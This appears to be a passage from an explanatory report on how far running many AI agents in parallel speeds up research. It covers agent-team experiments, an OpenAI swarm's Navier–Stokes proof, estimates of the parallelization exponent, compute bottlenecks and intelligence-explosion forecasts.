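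Letting the agents discuss the answers does not necessarily help either. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. One model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%, but Azhar and Warren don't know why.

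A swarm could therefore reject the solution even after one of its agents has found it. Azhar and Warren saw something similar in their earlier test, where blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model.

### Naam's argument: more speed, little more ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mainly help AI finish many problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

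Several results support him. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including debates and ensembles, on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With the same computing budget, the single agent almost always did as well or better, though the researchers acknowledge that very long reasoning can overwhelm it. In METR's speedrun test, an agent's first run tended to find the improvements it could make and leave little for later runs.

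According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, the philosopher Toby Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could finish in about half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

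Ord and Naam agree that returns diminish but draw different conclusions. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because he thinks that would make explosive growth in AI capabilities less likely. Naam considers the measured gains far too small to support forecasts of such growth, which rely on economic models of many researchers.

Naam's charts compare experimental results with the curves that those forecasts assume, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. He measures each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. The choice of curve matters far more at a billion agents than at 100. If ability rises by the same amount each time the number of agents grows tenfold, a hundred agents gain two units and a billion gain nine. If ability instead grows with the square root of the number of agents (λ = 0.5), a hundred agents gain about four units and a billion about 14,600.

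Both curves gain exactly one unit at ten agents, so an experiment with ten or fewer agents provides almost no basis for choosing between them. The gap between them at a billion agents comes mostly from the assumed shape. This weakens Naam's second chart and the forecasts he criticizes equally, because both extend a curve far beyond the number of agents anyone has tested. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten eventually, even if the agents could solve harder problems than the test contains.

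Naam also points to OpenAI's researchers, whose token use grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each ran rose by only 60%. Since the two counts aren't directly comparable, this is weak support for a claim about hard problems.

He acknowledges these limits. He would like more experimental data, expects to revise his estimates as evidence comes in, and has made predictions about newly released Anthropic data, which he treats as a natural experiment. A breakthrough in how well agents divide hard problems would undermine his conclusion, though he suspects that the structure of machine learning problems may prevent one. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, questions how much the argument matters while models keep improving so quickly. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects greater returns from swarms once agents learn to coordinate.

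The optimistic case for parallel agents also rests largely on speed. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng describes them as a new way to improve results, following larger training runs and longer reasoning, that doesn't keep users waiting. He believes that a very large number of agents will be able to work productively in parallel, but says that dividing a complex task among them is difficult, as it is with people.

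Naam distinguishes speed from ability, but for some problems enough speed amounts to a new ability. Someone who can make only a few attempts is very unlikely to solve a problem with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. Ten thousand attempts give a 63% chance, but if each took a day, one agent would need 27 years to make them all in a row. Naam's distinction is much stronger for problems that need an idea no copy of the model is likely to have.

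Adding agents also speeds up work only so far when later ideas depend on earlier ones. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps before it are finished. It scores each run on the share of steps completed and, separately, on the value of the best step reached. Extra agents can raise the share by working on several available steps at once. But if the best step is at the end of a long chain, they still have to wait for each earlier step in the chain to be finished. These are simulations, and nobody knows in advance what the network looks like for an unsolved problem.

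### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The strongest challenge to Naam's view is that a swarm of OpenAI agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, it was one of six Millennium Prize problems still open. The agents proved that a breakdown can occur when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

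OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28, and it began this effort after hearing rumors on September 1 that someone had resolved two of the problems. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, including some that asked for a proof that flows stay smooth and some that asked for a disproof.

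OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was its best prospect, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on.

People encouraged the groups to try different approaches, which reduces the risk that all the agents fail together. They later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received such guidance. It found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

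The groups made separate attempts, but the 10,000 agents in the successful group worked as a team, so the formula for repeated sampling doesn't apply to them. OpenAI does not describe how they divided the work. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes. If all of this came from the 10,000, each agent sent about three messages an hour on average and wrote roughly 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, which suggests that they spent most of their time working alone.

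Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The token count supports this, since 130 billion tokens would cost $7.8 million at the $60 per million output tokens estimated earlier for Claude Opus 4.7, although OpenAI's internal model may be cheaper or more expensive. The same money would pay 26 researchers for a year at METR's rate of $150 an hour. That is a low price given how long mathematicians had worked on the problem.

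### Was it the swarm or the model?

OpenAI's result doesn't show how much the swarm contributed, because too many other things changed at once. The model was new and, according to the company, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replaced it during the effort with a further-trained version. The agents also had the Euler result to work from, and people chose the problem and passed ideas between the groups. OpenAI reports no run with the same model and fewer agents, or with an older model and the same number of agents.

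The Euler result is the closest thing to a comparison. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000. The model could therefore settle a major open question with less than 1% of the agent-hours the larger group may have used. This suggests the quality of the model explains much of the success. But Navier–Stokes was probably the harder problem, so the Euler result doesn't show that 100 agents would have been enough for both.

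Ord's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the number of agents might have contributed. If using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, then using 10,000 agents helps as much as giving one agent 81 to 625 times as many. A single agent would then have needed between ten months and six years to match 88 hours of the swarm's work. This calculation extends a rule based on small swarms much too far to be reliable, and it assumes that a single agent could keep making progress for that long. If it is even roughly right, the swarm mostly saved time, as Naam would expect, but it saved enough to finish in four days a project that nobody would have waited for a single agent to complete.

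A dispute about credit makes the result even harder to interpret. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the company's model had solved its own version of the Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

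OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even without any leak, OpenAI learned from the rumor where to direct its agents. A swarm of agents working on randomly chosen problems might have found nothing with the same computing power.

### Why mathematics suits this method

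A mathematical proof is much easier to check than to find. Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It almost never approves a wrong proof, so it avoids the problem in the table above, where false approvals outnumber right answers. A single valid proof settles the question, however many attempts failed. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, because a small change, such as whether an outside force acts on the fluid, can produce a different problem.

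After the 88-hour search, translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, could do it. Because this check came only at the end, the agents still had to judge which unfinished arguments were worth pursuing during the search. The check ensured that a mistake in that judgment would waste time and tokens but not leave a false result.

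Failed attempts in mathematics also use no laboratory or test equipment, so an AI company can try a great many problems and publish the ones its agents solve. This makes the large set of results that OpenAI released on October 6 hard to interpret as evidence about swarms. Three hundred solutions would mean that the model can solve most of what it tries if it tried 500 problems, but only the easiest few if it tried 50,000. In either case, solving many separate problems is different from using many agents to solve a single harder problem. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that depended on a sign error, which is the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

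Few other fields can check answers this easily and strictly. Computer security is one, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. But if 10,000 agents each proposed a different way to improve an AI model in an afternoon, testing all the proposals would take 10,000 training runs.

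## Does a larger parallel workforce speed up research?

A larger parallel workforce should speed up research, but probably by much less than its size suggests. Under a pessimistic assumption about how well research can be divided, 50 times as many researchers would make progress about 4.8 times as fast. The need for experiments can shrink the gain further. When five AI researchers imagined their companies with 900 times as much thinking, they expected progress to be only 2 to 20 times faster. Estimates vary this widely because nobody has measured how far research can be divided, or how well extra thought can replace experiments.

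### The parallelization exponent

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth in technology = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Ord (2026) explains the terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A is the level of technology, which for AI might mean how efficiently algorithms use computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. β represents "fishing out", which means that later ideas take more work because the easy ones are found first. λ, the parallelization exponent, represents "stepping on toes", which means that people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate.

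If everything else stays the same, N times as many researchers make research N^λ times as fast.

| λ | Speed with 50 times as many researchers | Speed with 5,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 13 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 30 times |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 390 times |
| 1 | 50 times | 5,000 times |

An increase of 5,000 times is more plausible than it sounds. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models.

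The exponent applies to the number of researchers, not to how fast each one works. Suppose a company replaces every researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person. At λ = 0.4, research would go about 117 times as fast, because the number of copies contributes a factor of 30^0.4, or 3.9, and their speed contributes the full 30. At λ = 1, it would go 900 times as fast. Running 900 copies of each person at human speed would provide the same amount of thinking, but at λ = 0.4 research would go only 15 times as fast. These figures assume that nothing else, such as waiting for experiments, limits the researchers.

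The value of λ affects how a company should use its chips. In the earlier SemiAnalysis example, making each agent ten times faster meant running about 300 times fewer of them. Since 300^0.4 is about 10, having more agents or faster ones gives the same research speed at λ = 0.4. The company should run more agents if λ is higher than that, and faster agents if it is lower.

### What estimates of λ rest on

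The 0.4 figure has a weak basis. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used it in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post about slow corporations because it was around the harshest value he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering.

Historical growth rates are a poor guide to λ, because many values fit them equally well. When technology grows steadily, λ times the growth rate of research input must equal β times the growth rate of technology, so researchers can calculate only the ratio λ/β from these rates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume for a rough calculation that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the input to AI research both triple each year. The ratio is then 1, but λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.4. If a company suddenly had 50 times as many researchers, research would go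 50 times as fast in the first case and 4.8 times as fast in the second. Tadepalli (2026) likewise says in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that λ can be estimated only jointly with other parameters.

Estimating λ separately can give odd results. Chan and colleagues average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40, above the usual upper limit of 1. Taken literally, this would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. A more likely explanation is that the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the different people who published papers in each area. Computing power was also growing quickly over the same period, so some of the progress it made possible may have been attributed to researchers.

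A similar problem affects estimates for the wider economy. According to the OECD, an influential 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues calculated the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by scientists' wages. That spending also pays for equipment, so a doubling in this measure can mean more laboratories as well as more scientists, but a company that adds agents gets only the equivalent of more scientists.

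Small teams of agents offer more direct evidence. Ord estimates that making a swarm ten times larger is worth about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which implies a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the estimate comes from teams far smaller than the ones in forecasts.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt suggests a way to think about the question without knowing λ. People who doubt that a huge AI workforce would speed up research much can ask how much a small, slow one would hold it back. He compares three companies that each have the same total computing power.

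| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip use | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

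AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each calendar year gives them 50 years to work. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of a year. Because AutomatedCorp is better than NormalCorp in much the same ways that NormalCorp is better than SlowCorp, he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least 10 times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

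Very little of this comes from headcount. Greenblatt allows for more duplication in larger workforces by using an exponent of roughly 0.7 for the step from 800 people to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step to 200,000. Each step roughly triples the speed of research, although the first multiplies the staff by five and the second by 50. With the fiftyfold gain in serial speed, AutomatedCorp's workforce would be about 160 times as productive as NormalCorp's, before counting its higher quality. A guess of 20 therefore implies that limited computing power would prevent most of the potential gain.

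One commenter objected that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. AI companies have developed their methods around today's ratio of people to chips, so SlowCorp would struggle at first. A company that had always had so few people would have automated far more of its experiments. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had adapted in this way, and the commenter didn't know how well it would do. This objection considerably weakens the estimate of 10 to 20, but it gives no reason to expect a small speedup.

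Greenblatt considered a related objection, that AI companies may have balanced labor against chips so that losing researchers would hurt more than gaining them would help. In the same way, a wheat farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but one with 100 times more water grows hardly any extra. He doubts this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either input useless. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. Human researchers would look to them as AutomatedCorp's look to us. Unless returns happen to fall off right at human speed, he argues, the two steps should be about equally large.

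Another commenter objected to counting total computing power, because research might instead be limited by the number of experiments close in size to the latest models, which has not grown ten-million-fold. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a reduction equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models as weak as GPT-2.

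A third commenter warned that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt answered that even at λ = 0.4, a workforce 50 times larger would make research five times faster, and the AIs also think 50 times as fast. If he is right, disagreements about λ matter less than whether companies can run large numbers of agents at very high speed, since running them that fast takes far more computing power per agent.

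### A ceiling on useful researchers

Jones's equation allows research to go at any speed, given enough researchers. At λ = 0.4, a company could work 1,000 times as fast by hiring 32 million times as many people. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

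Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods people use to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use. Suppose a company goes from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 agents but can put only 20,000 of them to use. At λ = 0.4, research speeds up by a factor of 1.9 instead of 4.8, and another million agents would add nothing.

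Trammell sees two reasons for a ceiling on how much parallel work can speed up AI research. First, experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from others' results and spread themselves across promising directions. Because AI agents can share knowledge so easily, he expects the ceiling to make a large one-time jump when they replace people, but not to disappear. However, the agents' similarity to one another is a disadvantage. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

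The ceiling can rise as technology improves. Trammell's three cases describe what happens after AI has fully automated research and better algorithms let the same chips run more and more AI researchers.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology as a whole | It still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
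| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks this technology usually improved fast enough in the past that the main limit was a shortage of researchers. If so, we can learn almost nothing from historical data about where the ceiling is, because research seldom reached it. There is a little evidence from the large coding projects, where Cursor's first team of 20 agents and Carlini's 16 agents on the Linux kernel gained little from their numbers until people found better ways to divide the work, which raised the ceiling.

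Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools. The experiment would have to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR's test on the same problem could not separate the two because it varied the budget rather than the number of agents.

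One way to estimate λ would be to measure how long a single agent takes to match what N agents achieve in a day. According to Jones's equation, the single agent needs N^λ days, whatever the value of β. If it needs 4.8 days to match 50 agents, λ is 0.4, and if it needs 15, λ is 0.7. Repeating the test with 500 and 5,000 agents would show whether λ falls as the group grows, as it would if the speedup were approaching a ceiling.

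### Experiments as a second input

Without more chips, a larger workforce may just wait longer for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for limited computing power. Better-designed experiments might yield the same knowledge from fewer chips. But it might also be that even a carefully chosen idea needs a test of some minimum size.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about σ% more chips per worker. A high σ means that either input can largely replace the other, and at σ = 0 neither can. The next table gives the effect of making the workforce 50 times as large without adding computing power for experiments, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

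| σ | Total research effort | Research speed at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 7.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 2.58 | 19 times | 3.2 times |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite workforce could not raise research effort more than twofold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used labor and computing power as the two inputs, σ was 2.58, so labor could replace much of the computing power. When they replaced computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the latest models that each company could run, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

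Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They may have bought more chips because chips had become cheap, which would mean that computing and researchers' labor are good substitutes. Or they may have had to pay for larger experiments because more labor could not replace them.

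Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was nine times that of its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

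### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

The strongest claims about parallel AI researchers concern a feedback loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could keep progress accelerating even if a company never got another chip.

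The argument uses the ratio λ/β, often called r. Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Forethought estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months and that it has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1.

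Forethought acknowledges that a fixed supply of chips would slow the loop, but points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu explain that this wouldn't help if useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the best model, because better algorithms would increase the effective size of that model as much as they increased the capacity for experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

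Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although the 90% intervals for two of them extend well below 1. They calculate that if r stayed at its average and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That calculation uses the doubtful λ of 1.40. With the same average r, the time would rise to nearly two years if λ were 1, and to about four and a half years if λ were 0.4. Poor returns to parallel work could therefore delay the acceleration by years, but would not prevent it. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year, so the equations may fail for extremely large workforces.

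Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' capabilities, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic staff had become four times as productive, as they said in a survey, the gain would have been about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, but that the effect is growing.

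Tadepalli questions whether enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which determines how much AI labor a given set of chips can supply. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the number of agents grows but research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do, and if only capability improves, the same number of agents has to cover more tasks.

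Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In 80% of them, the main obstacle was a shortage of AI labor due to low efficiency, rather than tasks AI could not do. This is a good argument that workforce size matters. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would probably lower the 49% figure.

Ord adds that each round of the loop takes time, however many agents there are, because the next system must be built and trained before it can help. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. If every round took three months, there would be four a year, and a larger workforce could only make each one bring a bigger improvement. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not approach the infinite speed some models predict unless the time per round shrank toward zero. Improving an existing system without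 retraining it from scratch would shorten the rounds, though nobody knows by how much.

### Thirty fast copies of every colleague

People who run AI experiments expect those experiments to be the main limit on research speed. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, and its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

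The researchers thought overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. The earlier formula gave 117 times at λ = 0.4, a pessimistic value, and 900 times at λ = 1. Even the researchers' highest guess is about a sixth of the pessimistic figure, and the difference is roughly what they expected to lose while waiting for experiments.

One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously. Others thought the copies could learn more from each experiment by watching runs constantly, stopping unpromising ones early and catching subtle mistakes, such as testing a confused question. The researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One believed that people already choose well and that noisy results limit any improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments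 provide most of the value, and that the copies might find more of these.

Small experiments would gain most from a larger workforce, because writing the code takes most of the effort. Large ones would gain less, since researchers usually fix bugs at a smaller scale first. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher said that training on human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2, though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

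The sample of five researchers, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, is small and probably unrepresentative. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research, so the researchers had never worked with anything like these copies. Their expectation fits what has since happened at OpenAI, where agent use has grown much faster than the number of experiments per person.

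### From 200,000 coders to fourfold progress

Forecasts that sound extreme often assume that research speeds up far less than the workforce grows. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, supposes that a leading company runs 200,000 AI coders but improves its algorithms only about four times as fast as before.

Amdahl's law is one way to explain such a low number. If coding took up three-quarters of the time needed for research and the agents made it instantaneous, the remaining quarter would limit the speedup to a factor of four, however many coders were added. Greenblatt's guess of 20 for AutomatedCorp uses the same 200,000 copies, a number he says is basically the one in *AI 2027* for a later stage, when AI can do both research and coding. Because both estimates assume the same number of agents, the fivefold difference between them comes from what the agents can do and how fast they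 work.

According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project used a Jones-style equation in its 2025 modeling. Trammell notes that the project's AI Futures Model also has a term for "research taste", or judgment about what to try, which can improve in each AI without adding more AIs. He says that no model used by economists or AI forecasters has yet included a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Forecasts may therefore discount the contribution of the first 200,000 agents realistically and still greatly overestimate what the next 20 million would add.

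### Laboratories, clinical trials and construction

Outside software, thinking is a smaller part of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The same agents could therefore transform software design but barely speed up the search for cancer drugs.

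*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides research effort into thinking and physical inputs, such as equipment and manual work, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70% of research spending. With 50 times as much thinking and no more physical input, effort rises by a factor of 50^0.7, or about 15. At λ = 0.4, research then goes three times as fast, compared with 4.8 times if research needed only thinking. Even this may overstate the speedup, because scientists' wages also pay for manual work.

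Clinical trials limit the gain from faster drug design. If a new medicine takes two years to design and eight for trials and approval, designing it 100 times faster only cuts the total from ten years to just over eight. Agents could help more by choosing better candidates. If one in five drugs passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Testing more drugs at once is possible too, but it requires more patients, doctors and manufacturing.

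Chan and colleagues expect scientific experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulation to slow technological progress even if AI becomes superhuman at most things. For example, AI might design a vaccine very quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each person.

The AI industry has the same problem because new chips and data centers typically take years to build. Arguments for a rapid acceleration therefore concentrate on software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

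One researcher in Forethought's interviews thought that a company with abundant AI labor should use it to get physical results faster. Robotics and the control of fusion reactors both need real-world data, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with how fast the copies could think. The researcher imagined advanced laboratories, perhaps very different from those with human staff, designed to keep a vast number of AI scientists supplied with results, but these would have to be built first.
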